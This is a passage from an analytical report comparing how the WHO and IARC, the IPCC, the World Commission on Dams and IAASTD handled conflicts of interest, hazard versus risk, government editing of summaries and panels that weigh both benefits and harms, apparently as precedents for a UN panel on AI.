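The WHO published the names of its H1N1 Emergency Committee when it ended the emergency in August 2010. Five members and an adviser had declared interests, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. Arnold Monto, for example, had consulted for five drug companies, for less than $10,000 in each case. The WHO judged that none of the interests justified excluding anyone. It might easily have defended that judgment in April 2009, but by 2010 many people had already assumed something worse. The Council of Europe's rapporteur wanted the WHO to name such experts from the outset.

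In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ*, Chan denied that commercial interests had entered her decisions "for one second", but accepted that the WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry. Two days later the WHO expressed regret that it had not listed the 2004 advisers' industry connections, according to CIDRAP's *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010).

The review also had a problem with independence. Mackenzie, who had chaired the Emergency Committee, and Anthony Evans, who had served on it, were at first members of the committee reviewing its work. Both resigned before the review was finished. The review's main finding still deserves weight because the reviewers had access to documents, but they could only look for signs of influence that someone had recorded or would admit to, and experts who sincerely shared the industry's outlook would have left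 none.

### The difference between hazard and risk

In the WHO's other disputes, two groups of its own experts seemed to contradict each other. A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is at the exposures people actually have. A shark is a hazard, but it poses no risk to someone who stays on the beach.

IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, assesses hazards. Its experts classify agents, including chemicals, viruses, jobs and habits, by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. IARC puts both processed meat and tobacco smoking in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", but when it classified processed meat in 2015, it cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

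### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015, 17 experts from 11 countries met at IARC to decide whether it could cause cancer. They classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", or Group 2A. IARC (2015) based this on "limited" evidence linking it to non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, mostly farmers and other workers, and "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals. "Limited" means the studies found a believable link but could not rule out chance or some other cause.

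In May 2016 a joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on pesticide residues considered whether traces of glyphosate in food endanger the people who eat it. The meeting took IARC's classification into account and concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans exposed via the diet" (WHO, 2016).

The two conclusions are compatible. A chemical might cause cancer in someone who sprays it for 30 years and do nothing to someone who eats bread made from the sprayed wheat. Farmers can therefore take little reassurance from the 2016 finding, and the 2015 finding is weak evidence about the risk of eating bread.

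The distinction does not settle the whole dispute, because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, asked much the same question as IARC and reached the opposite answer. In November 2015 it concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, according to EFSA's *Glyphosate*.

IARC and the regulators disagreed partly because they used different evidence. IARC uses only publicly available studies, and it left out some industry animal studies because the published tables gave too little detail to check. Regulators also use unpublished studies that companies submit to them. IARC's rule lets outsiders check its reasoning but can exclude good data. Using unpublished studies gives regulators more data, but the public has to trust both the regulator and the company that paid for the studies.

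The experts also weighed the public evidence differently. A study of more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators had found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. IARC thought the study had not followed them long enough to outweigh the other studies. A longer follow-up of the same group, published in 2018, again found no link, but a 2019 analysis that pooled it with other studies found a higher risk among the most heavily exposed people.

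### Aspartame

Aspartame is a sweetener in many diet drinks. This time IARC and the joint WHO and Food and Agriculture Organization committee on food additives announced their findings together, on 14 July 2023. FSAI's *Aspartame* (2023), published by Ireland's food safety regulator, explains that IARC assessed how strong the evidence was that aspartame could cause cancer, while the additives committee assessed the risk to the public from eating it.

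IARC put aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", because of limited evidence linking it to a type of liver cancer. The additives committee looked beyond cancer. It reviewed all the biochemical, toxicological and epidemiological studies since its first evaluation in 1981, according to Leprêtre (2023), a food law specialist. It kept the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For an adult weighing 70 kilograms, that comes to

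40 × 70 = 2,800 milligrams a day.

A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 milligrams, so the adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit. Someone who drinks one can a day can accept both findings without changing that habit.

### Does a body that looks only for danger find too much of it?

IARC's record of classifications looks suspicious at first. The table compares its May 2017 tally, reproduced in Oregon State University's *Agents Classified by the IARC Monographs, Volumes 1–118* (2017), with the tally in ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026).

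| IARC category | May 2017 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: carcinogenic | 120 | 135 |
| Group 2A: probably carcinogenic | 81 | 98 |
| Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic | 294 | 329 |
| Group 3: not classifiable | 505 | 498 |
| Group 4: probably not carcinogenic | 1 | Abolished |
| Total | 1,001 | 1,060 |

In more than 40 years, IARC placed only caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon, in Group 4. It abolished the category in 2019 and moved caprolactam to Group 3. Between 2017 and 2026, the three cancer groups grew by 67 agents, while the number of agents outside those groups fell by eight.

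IARC's defenders reply that it picks agents that people are exposed to and that scientists already have some reason to suspect. It can therefore find many hazards without being biased, just as a clinic that sees only patients with chest pain will diagnose heart disease more often than one that sees everyone. This selection can also explain the growth since 2017, because IARC tends to return to an agent when new evidence against it appears.

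Selection explains why IARC finds many carcinogens, but not why it cleared only one agent when it could not classify 505 others. For that, the standard of proof matters more. Suppose researchers give a chemical to 50 animals, a typical group size, and none develops a certain rare tumour. If the chemical caused that tumour in 1 animal in 100, the chance of seeing none would be

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The study would therefore miss the effect about 60% of the time, even though a cancer that struck 1 person in 100 would be a public health disaster. A body that requires good evidence before calling something harmless will rarely reach that conclusion, whatever its members hope to find.

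Other parts of IARC's record count against a strong bias. Experts who wanted to find danger would not have left nearly half of all agents unclassified. IARC has also downgraded some agents. It moved coffee from Group 2B to Group 3 in 2016, and IARC (2019) lists the weedkiller amitrole in Group 3, although it had earlier been in Group 2B.

A milder bias is harder to rule out. For IARC's 60th anniversary, its scientists wrote an article on the programme's progress that highlights the 24 agents newly placed in Group 1 since 2008–2009, according to IARC (2026). Confirmed carcinogens are a natural measure of success for such a programme, and it gets little credit for finding that an agent is harmless. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the programme may put more effort into the results that people count. We cannot tell from the tally whether this has happened. A better test would compare IARC's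 judgments with those of other bodies that assessed whether the same agents were hazards, and glyphosate is only one such case.

Whatever its members' leanings, IARC can use its categories to report only that an agent causes cancer, that it might, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A government that relied on IARC alone would therefore never receive reassurance, even though reassurance is the more informative message from a cautious adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model.

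### Two sound answers and a confused public

Journalists reported the two glyphosate findings as a contradiction. *UN panel says weedkiller 'unlikely' to cause cancer* (2016) said the second "appeared to contradict" the first, and the Guardian's report, summarised in SEJ's *Glyphosate Unlikely To Pose Risk To Humans, UN/WHO Study Says* (2016), said it "flatly contradicts" the earlier finding. The second finding came out two days before an important European vote on relicensing glyphosate. Each side could quote the WHO, since opponents of the chemical had rallied around IARC's conclusion and Monsanto welcomed the new one, as Agri-Pulse's *Glyphosate unlikely to pose cancer risk through diet, WHO says* (2016) reported.

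For aspartame, the WHO put both conclusions in one press release instead of publishing them 14 months apart. This probably helped, but Ingredients Network, a trade publication whose readers work with sweeteners, still attributed IARC's "limited evidence" finding to the additives committee in *JECFA expert committee reconfirms aspartame safety at approved levels* (2023).

Separate AI bodies could cause the same confusion. Testers who find that a model gives accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus have identified a hazard, but the risk also depends on how many people would try, whether they have the laboratory skills, and how well the safeguards work. Another group could study the same model in schools and offices and correctly conclude that it was safe there. A minister who saw both findings would need someone to explain that the groups had studied different questions. A figure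 like the acceptable daily intake would also be harder to use to settle the matter, since nobody has measured what level of access to such a model is safe.

A single body would have avoided the mixed messages about glyphosate, but it might have hidden a real disagreement. IARC belongs to the WHO but reaches its own conclusions, as it did on Chernobyl despite the WHO's 1959 agreement with the IAEA. IARC's dispute with EFSA drew public attention to how much regulators relied on unpublished studies. More than a million Europeans signed a petition asking, among other things, for regulators to base pesticide approvals on published studies. In 2019 the European Union changed its food law so that EFSA would publish the studies companies submit.

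## How does the IPCC treat harms, remedies and extreme outcomes?

The WHO had two separate groups of experts judge glyphosate, and many people thought they contradicted each other. The IPCC assesses both how much harm climate change could do and what governments could do about it within one organisation, but gives these questions to different authors. In 1988 the UN General Assembly asked it to assess climate change's impact and "realistic response strategies", according to Keating (2026), in *Q&A*. The panel's rules require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy".

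### Three reports and a line-by-line approval

Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways of cutting emissions. Each group writes a long report every six or seven years, and a synthesis report then combines them. The authors are volunteers who do no new research for the panel. They review published work, which the IPCC puts at about 50,000 papers a year. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. The 2021 physical science report had 234 authors, who had to address about 78,000 comments.

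The authors also draft a Summary for Policymakers, usually a few dozen pages long. Delegates from the 195 member governments meet to approve it line by line, and a sentence stays in only if no government holds out against it. Authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole and can't rewrite them, so approval mostly affects what the summary leaves out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments agreed to keep the UN panel on AI free of their influence, although developing countries had wanted a larger role.

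Authors describe uncertainty on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and depends on how much evidence there is and how far the experts agree. Likelihood is a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

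The IPCC's likelihood terms can change what a range means. In 2013 IPCC authors projected that a scenario with very high emissions would bring 3.2 to 5.4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100. In 2021 they gave 3.3 to 5.7°C for the scenario that succeeded it, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. The 2013 authors called their range "likely", which allows up to a one in three chance that the truth lies outside it, while the 2021 authors called theirs "very likely", which allows at most one in ten. The 2013 range covered 90% of the models' results, but the authors called it only "likely" because models can share the same mistakes. The team behind the American Reactor Safety Study, by contrast, drew its error bounds too narrowly.

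Findings about catastrophes tend to rate low on the IPCC's confidence scale, because thin evidence and expert disagreement both lower confidence, and both are normal for events that have never happened. Authors who fill a short summary with their firmest findings will therefore tend to leave out the worst possibilities, even if nobody wants to hide them.

### Has the IPCC understated the worst outcomes?

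Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed comparisons between climate projections and later observations. They found that scientists had tended to project too little change, particularly in Working Group I's reports, and called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In one such comparison, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues (2007) found that sea level had risen about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's central projection had been less than 2. According to Pieuvre.ca, a Quebec news site, a 2009 review of hundreds of studies found several effects that scientists had underestimated and none they had overestimated.

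Brysse and her co-authors suggested that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation were part of the cause. Scientists who raise a false alarm may lose their colleagues' respect, but few people blame those who understate a risk. The IPCC's approval meetings can't explain the caution in one of the paper's cases, the loss of ozone over the Arctic, because a separate international assessment covers that subject.

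Their other main case was the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by several metres if it collapsed. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This left out most of the effect of ice flowing faster into the sea, because "a basis in published literature is lacking". The IPCC warned that larger rises were possible, but many readers noticed only the upper figure of 59 centimetres. Leaving a process out of a projection amounts to assuming it has no effect, which none of the experts believed.

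This evidence is limited, since Brysse and her colleagues chose their cases rather than sampling them, and they acknowledged some overprediction. Projections of global temperature, the most closely watched measure, have a better record. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including the IPCC's. After adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual amounts of greenhouse gases, they found that 14 of the 17 matched the warming that followed.

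The IPCC has also changed how it handles the ice sheets. In the 2021 physical science report, scientists projected a "likely" sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and added with low confidence that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. They also told governments that risk assessments should include unlikely outcomes such as the collapse of an ice sheet, an abrupt change in ocean circulation, or warming well above the very likely range. Governments approved all of these statements for the summary. The panel's remit and approval procedure were the same as in 2007, so neither had made the earlier omission inevitable.

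Experts can also describe an extreme outcome accurately and still give it too little attention. In 2021 Florian Jehn and colleagues used text-mining software to count how often IPCC reports mentioned each level of warming, and compared the counts with how probable each level was. Warming of 3°C or more was mentioned less often than its probability warranted. Their 2022 paper, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, found that the first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C about equally often, but in the sixth only 14% of the mentions were above 2°C. Researchers expect warming of 2.5 to 3°C on current trends.

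Part of that shift has an innocent explanation. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set goals of limiting warming to well below 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C, and asked the IPCC for a special report on the lower goal. A count of temperatures also misses studies that identify a hot future by its scenario name. Still, readers have less information about a 3°C world than about a 1.5°C one, partly because of the goals governments set.

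*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made the same complaint about the worst outcomes. It called the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". None of the IPCC's special reports had dealt with it, and the paper proposed one that would, along with a research agenda on mass extinction, mass deaths from causes such as famine, disease, war and extreme weather, and the ways one crisis sets off another. It included a projection that about two billion people could be living with average annual temperatures above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today.

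Kemp and his colleagues blamed the neglect on international temperature goals and on a scientific culture of avoiding drama that the IPCC's consensus procedures can make worse. Their case isn't independent of the text-mining studies, because Kemp was an author of those too. Matthew Burgess and two colleagues replied in the same journal that some of the paper's evidence came from implausibly high emissions scenarios. They wanted researchers neither to understate nor to overstate catastrophic risks.

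### The emissions scenario that was too high

That reply was part of a longer argument about the scenario RCP8.5. Modellers published it in 2011 to represent the top end, roughly the 90th percentile, of what researchers then expected if governments did nothing about the climate. It assumed that coal use would increase about fivefold by 2100. Emissions rose roughly as fast as it assumed until the early 2010s. Growth then flattened, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to a medium scenario.

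Many researchers nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the future to expect without new policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, an energy and emissions researcher, argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming. Mann (2020) objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that an opinion writer had already used Hausfather's argument to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. Like American nuclear officials' complaints about the Brookhaven estimates, this objection was about how people would use the finding, and it has no bearing on whether the finding was right.

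There was a scientific case for keeping a high-emissions scenario. Warming could release more carbon dioxide and methane from soils and permafrost, so moderate human emissions might have the effect of high ones. Some dangers also appear only at high temperatures, and scientists can't study them without modelling a world that hot.

The IPCC does not write these scenarios, but it reviews a literature that relied on them heavily. In 2021 one chapter of the physical science report judged emissions as high as RCP8.5's to be unlikely, given changes in the energy sector. The Summary for Policymakers left out that judgement and showed the results for such emissions beside those for four other scenarios. Delegates and journalists who read only the summary could not tell that its most alarming results were also among the least probable. Leaving out detail exaggerated an extreme outcome in this case,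 whereas in 2007 it had hidden one.

In April 2026 the modellers who prepare scenarios for the next assessment judged emissions that high to be "implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent trends. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, explained that the modellers had been planning for years to replace the old scenarios. The highest new scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C. The modellers also dropped the lowest-emission futures, and the lowest scenario now peaks at about 1.7°C.

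The top of the new range, 4.4°C, matches the IPCC's 2021 best estimate for the discarded level of emissions. Warming depends on how much people emit and how strongly the climate responds, and modellers now have good grounds to rule out the highest emissions but not the strongest responses. Critics who say the IPCC exaggerates and critics who say it understates the danger can therefore both be right, because the first charge is mainly about emissions and the second is mainly about the climate's response.

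The correction did not lead more people to believe the panel. In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, although the modellers did not work for the IPCC and had admitted no error. He repeated the attack after the UN climate talks in November. In *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, Yandell (2026) found that no UN climate group had withdrawn any science.

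### What governments take out

The clearest case of governments cutting a summary came in Berlin in April 2014, when they met to approve Working Group III's summary. The draft included figures that showed emissions growth by country income group, with emissions rising fast in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several developing countries feared that others would use the grouping to demand more of them. The delegates could not agree, so the figures were cut from the summary but stayed in the longer technical summary and the chapters.

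Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, described a second cut. A small group reviewing his section of the summary had to delete any text that made even one government uncomfortable, which removed almost 75% of the section. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. He did not accuse anyone of inserting false statements. The distortion came from omission, as at the Atomic Energy Commission, but here readers could find the missing material in the full report.

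These cuts concerned who was responsible for emissions, but more recent disputes have concerned extreme outcomes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes one in Hangzhou, China, where governments met to agree chapter outlines for the seventh assessment. The scientists proposed a chapter called "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system". A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. India and Saudi Arabia opposed the term in the title, and Saudi Arabia argued that tipping points needed more research before the IPCC assessed them. Switzerland, Senegal, France and others defended the term.

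After four days the delegates settled on a longer title that mentioned tipping points only as an example of "critical thresholds", with a footnote to define the term. The topic stayed in, so the practical effect may be small. But governments also postponed a separate expert meeting on tipping points, which Saudi Arabia had said could overstate confidence in them. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, replied that disagreement was why experts should meet. A few objectors also got plain-language overviews of each chapter dropped, though a large majority of the governments that spoke had supported them.

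Governments have argued even longer over when the reports should appear. Many of them, including European countries, small island states, Chad and Nepal, want all three published before the UN finishes its next review of progress on climate change, the "global stocktake", in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them later. They argue that developing countries need more time to produce research and review drafts. The October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

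*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetable options that remained. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would finish the other reports by October 2028, and two would leave at least one until 2029. The dispute is therefore about whether governments will have the evidence on impacts and remedies when they review their own efforts. The request for more time may be sincere, since the schedule would give authors less than three years, but a delay would also suit governments that expect the mitigation report to embarrass them.

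On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but deferred talks on the timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment report (AR7) to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Vautard said the work could go on, "but under very difficult conditions". The United States missed an IPCC session for the first time, in Hangzhou, and announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing from the panel. Governments find it hard to disown the IPCC's summaries because they have to consent to them, but this requirement has not kept every government in the panel.

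### Optimism about remedies

The IPCC does not promote remedies, yet its mitigation reports have relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale, a remedy that barely existed. In 2010 governments agreed to try to hold warming below 2°C, and researchers used economic models to look for the cheapest ways of doing it. Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist at the University of Manchester, counted 400 scenarios behind the IPCC's 2014 report that gave at least an even chance of meeting that goal. Of these, 344 (86%) included large-scale carbon dioxide removal later on. The other 56 had global emissions peaking around 2010, which did not happen.

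The models favoured removal partly because of how they treat time. They typically discount future costs by about 5% a year, so removing carbon at a cost of $100 in 60 years' time counts today as

100 ÷ 1.05⁶⁰ ≈ $5.

A model that minimises total cost will therefore delay expensive emissions cuts and rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air later. Most of these scenarios relied on power stations that would burn plants, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and bury the carbon dioxide released. In a typical 2°C scenario, this method would remove about 12 billion tonnes a year by 2100. In 2024 researchers estimated that all the new removal methods together were removing about 1.3 million tonnes a year, so the typical scenario needed more than 9,000 times as much.

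The IPCC warned in its 2014 summary that the availability and scale of carbon removal were uncertain, but the impression remained that warming could be limited to 2°C. That suited governments that had promised to meet this target. Governments had chosen the target, modellers had looked for ways to meet it, and the IPCC had reviewed their findings, so nobody had to lobby the IPCC to create this impression.

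Governments now argue openly about how the IPCC should describe carbon removal. At the Hangzhou meeting, Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, wanted the physical science authors to write about the "capacity" of carbon removal instead of its "limits". It also wanted guidelines for counting carbon dioxide removed directly from the sea. France, Germany and others objected that scientists understood too little about the effects on marine life. The outline of the mitigation report now includes a chapter on the potentials, limits and risks of removal, and a combined assessment of AI should aim for a similar balance.

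The IPCC also favoured a remedy in a 2011 press release, when it announced a special report on renewable energy by saying that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by mid-century. The exact figure, 77%, came from the most optimistic of 164 scenarios, just over half of which put the share above 27%. Sven Teske of Greenpeace, a lead author of the IPCC report, had helped to write the study behind the 77% scenario. The Chernobyl Forum similarly led its news release with the lowest available death toll.

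### Rules on conflicts of interest

The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy within days of that press release, though it had been preparing one for months. In January 2010 it had admitted that its 2007 impacts report was wrong to claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. In its August 2010 report, the council found that the summary of the impacts report had assigned high confidence to some claims with little evidence behind them. It also recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy, which the panel lacked. A Dutch government agency that checked the 2007 impacts report found no errors that undermined its main conclusions, but noted that the summary had focused on harmful effects, an approach governments had agreed to.

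The policy covers the panel's elected leaders, authors, review editors and support staff. It defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. A strongly held opinion does not count if the person has nothing to gain from it. The panel deals with opinions by choosing author teams with a balance of views. An expert with a conflict can still take part if nobody without one could make the same contribution. The panel keeps declarations of interests confidential. The WHO's experience in 2010 suggests this is a weakness, because outsiders can't judge an interest they can't see.

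A committee applies the policy, and in February 2025 it reported finding no conflicts. The policy does not cover observer organisations, and at the same meeting Britain objected to admitting the Gas Exporting Countries Forum, a group of gas-producing states, as an observer. Britain gave way when Saudi Arabia threatened to block the other 16 applicants. Saudi Arabia also opposed Switzerland's request for guidelines on such cases. Governments have the largest stakes, since some earn much of their income from oil and gas, yet they approve the summaries without declaring any interests.

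### Scope or procedure?

Limiting the IPCC to harms would not have prevented the dispute over tipping points or the omission of the ice sheets in 2007. Tipping points are a harm, and governments would still have had to approve the text, so three or four of them could still have forced the same change of title. Scientists would still have sought consensus, and would still have left out the ice sheets when they couldn't agree. The 2014 figures on national emissions might never have come up, but a panel on harms would face a similar quarrel over which countries' emissions had caused the damage.

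A panel that assessed only harms might have been slower to correct its worst-case scenario, RCP8.5. The case against that scenario rested on coal use, the price of renewables and the effects of policy, which Working Group III covers. Experts on harm need to know how likely people are to create the dangerous conditions, and experts on remedies often know more about that.

Only the optimism about carbon removal and renewables came from covering remedies. That optimism did not lead Working Group I to revise its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which is some evidence that separate author teams protect a judgement about danger from optimism about remedies. But the teams were not fully separate, because they shared scenarios. The two lowest-emission scenarios of the five that Working Group I used in 2021 also assumed that people would eventually remove more carbon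 dioxide than they emitted, so the mildest futures in the physical science report depended on the same unproven remedy.

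## What happened when one panel judged both benefits and harms?

The IPCC gives climate harms and remedies to separate teams. Two other international bodies each had one group judge both the benefits and the harms of a disputed technology, so they are the closest precedents for the UN panel on AI. The World Commission on Dams, in *Dams and Development* (2000), judged how well large dams had served the countries that built them. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) reviewed farming worldwide and finished in 2008 after a long dispute over genetically modified crops.

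### Twelve commissioners who disagreed about dams

By the 1990s large dams were among the most fiercely contested projects in the developing world, and campaigners wanted an independent review of those the World Bank had helped pay for. In April 1997 the bank and IUCN, a conservation organisation, invited supporters and opponents of large dams to a workshop in Switzerland, where they agreed to set up a commission. The organisers had planned to start that November, but anti-dam groups protested that the proposed list of members lacked balance, and the two sides did not agree on the 12 members until January 1998, according to Himal's *Dam fundamentalism*.

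Kader Asmal, the chair, was South Africa's water minister and had approved a new stage of one of the southern hemisphere's largest dams. Göran Lindahl ran ABB, which AlterNet's *How we lost our best opportunity to ensure safer dams* (2010) describes as the world's largest supplier of hydroelectric generators. Medha Patkar led the resistance to dams on India's Narmada River. Supporters, opponents and people with mixed views held equal shares of the seats, according to AlterNet's *Damming the World Bank* (2005). All members served as individuals, and 53 governments, companies, charities and other bodies pledged money without conditions.

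The commissioners met nine times in two and a half years. They ordered eight detailed case studies, reviews of dam-building in India and China, 17 papers on particular themes and a survey of 125 dams, and received 947 submissions. In all, they examined about 1,000 of the world's 45,000 large dams, and they warned against treating the results as a final verdict.

They also judged each dam against the targets its own builders had set when they asked for approval. Both sides could accept this standard, because an engineer could hardly call those targets biased against dams, and an opponent could check whether the builders had met them.

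### What the commissioners found

Of the 81 dams in the survey with usable cost figures, almost three-quarters cost more than planned. The average overrun was 56%, or 21% after adjusting for inflation. The commissioners also collected other organisations' figures.

| Who supplied the figures | Dams or projects | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank | 10 | 2% |
| Asian Development Bank | 23 | 16% |
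| World Bank, hydropower | 70 | 27% |
| World Bank, multi-purpose dams | 10 | 39% |
| The commission's own survey | 81 | 56% |
| International Rivers Network, a campaign group | 14 | 242% |

The lenders reported smaller cost overruns on dams than the campaigners did. This gap could arise without anyone falsifying figures, because eight of the campaigners' 14 dams were in India, where costs had run far over budget. The commissioners pooled all the samples, 248 dams in total, and found an average overrun of just over 50%, or about 40% without the campaigners' list and the survey's Indian dams. A panel of only lenders or only campaigners might have published just its own figures. Even the lenders' figures showed overruns, so people who distrusted each other's numbers could still agree that dams tend to cost more than their builders expect.

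Many of the dams surveyed missed their targets. Almost half of the 52 irrigation dams watered less land than planned, and about 70% of the 29 water supply dams fell short. More than half of the 63 hydropower dams also fell short, and hydropower dams came closer on average only because a few greatly exceeded their targets.

A dam that misses its targets was planned too optimistically, but it may still have been worth building. Kariba, on the border of Zambia and Zimbabwe, earned an economic return of 14.5% a year instead of the planned 16.5%, which is still a good investment if you leave out its social and environmental costs. Grand Coulee, in the north-western United States, produces electricity for $475–600 million a year less than gas plants would. But its irrigation scheme cost more than it was worth, even on generous assumptions.

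The commissioners estimated that dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. The range is wide because few governments had counted properly. Estimates for India alone ran from 21 to 33 million, and many counts left out people who had lost land to canals and power stations. Poor and indigenous people had often borne the losses while others received the water and electricity, so the commissioners rejected a "balance-sheet" approach, in which a large enough total benefit would cancel out the harm. They reported that dams supplied 19% of the world's electricity and supported 12–16% of its food production, but did not combine these figures with the losses into a net verdict.

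### One signature with a comment attached

All the commissioners signed the report, which many people in the industry had thought impossible. Patkar, who missed the final meeting, signed too but attached a two-page comment explaining where she differed. She accepted many of the findings but disagreed with the conclusions the others drew from them. She saw the poor record of dams as a symptom of an unjust model of development, and she saw no reason for optimism about doing better. She also warned that developers would dominate the negotiations with local people that the commission recommended. At the launch she told IPS, a news agency, that the commission's composition was the reason it had not called for a moratorium on dams.

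Her complaint is some evidence that a mixed panel softens its conclusions. But it concerns the recommendations, where members had to bargain over what governments should do. She did not claim that her colleagues had softened the figures on costs or displacement.

### Who believed the commission?

Critics of dams reported the commission's findings on benefits as well as harms. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank, said in *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000) that large dams had generally produced considerable benefits, then listed the failures. Critics could easily concede the benefits because the commission had confirmed most of their complaints. More than 100 campaign groups responded to the launch by calling for a halt to all dam projects until they had been reviewed against the commission's recommendations.

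Supporters of dams were less willing to accept the harms. In September 1999 John Briscoe, the World Bank's senior water adviser, praised the commission's "absolutely extraordinary process", as AlterNet recalled in 2005. After the commission published its report, the bank endorsed the broad principles but declined to adopt the 26 guidelines, which it would use only as a reference. Briscoe became one of the commission's best-known critics. In India, *WCD report* (2000), an article in the national newspaper The Hindu, accused the commissioners of deliberately choosing data to prove a case against dams. The Indian water ministry rejected the guidelines and said it would keep building dams. China's government also rejected the report.

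The charge of selective data has some merit. China had nearly half of the world's large dams, yet none of the eight detailed case studies came from China or India, though each had a country review. The lenders' own figures also showed overruns, so the choice of dams could have inflated the commission's averages but is unlikely to have created the problem.

Both governments had also had a chance to shape the work through their water ministries, which belonged to a 68-member forum that advised the commissioners. China's ministry gave money as well. But forum members did not have to endorse the report, and an official from the Chinese ministry who had been one of the original commissioners resigned before the end, so nobody who signed the report had to defend it inside either government.

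The governments objected mainly to the commission's advice. The commissioners wanted developers to sign legally enforceable agreements with the people they displaced, and indigenous peoples to be able to refuse a project. A minister could accept every figure on costs and still reject the advice as a veto over national policy. The rejections are therefore only weak evidence that governments disbelieve panels that cover both benefits and harms, and better evidence that they resist panels that tell them what to do, which neither of the AI bodies does.

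Some governments did act. Sri Lanka appointed a committee to hear the grievances of people affected by dams. In 2004 the European Union required large hydropower projects that sold carbon credits into its emissions market to respect the commission's guidelines. Meanwhile, the World Bank began lending more for hydropower again.

### The farming assessment that lost its companies

The World Bank started IAASTD in 2002, and Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, directed it. As at the IPCC, scientists reviewed published evidence and governments approved the summaries. Unlike the IPCC, IAASTD had a governing bureau that included 22 people from campaign, consumer and producer groups as well as 30 government representatives. According to *Global Engagements with Global Assessments* (2008), its founders were responding to complaints that experts from rich countries had dominated earlier assessments.

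More than 400 scientists wrote the reports, which examined how research and farming practice could reduce hunger and poverty. The reports covered trade, land, water and traditional knowledge. Genetically modified crops, whose DNA scientists have altered, for example to resist insects or weedkillers, were only a small part of the work but caused the most trouble.

Two companies that sold such crops, Monsanto and Syngenta, took part from the beginning but left before the end. GMWatch's *How the science media failed the IAASTD*, by a critic of the crops, dates their resignations to October 2007. Adam (2008) reported in the Guardian that BASF also resigned. A spokesman for CropLife International, the industry's association, said its members could not get their views into the drafts, including that biotechnology was key to reducing poverty and hunger. Global Agriculture's *Monsanto, Syngenta withdraw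 from IAASTD* points out that the companies had helped choose the lead scientists. This makes it harder to argue that the panel was stacked against them.

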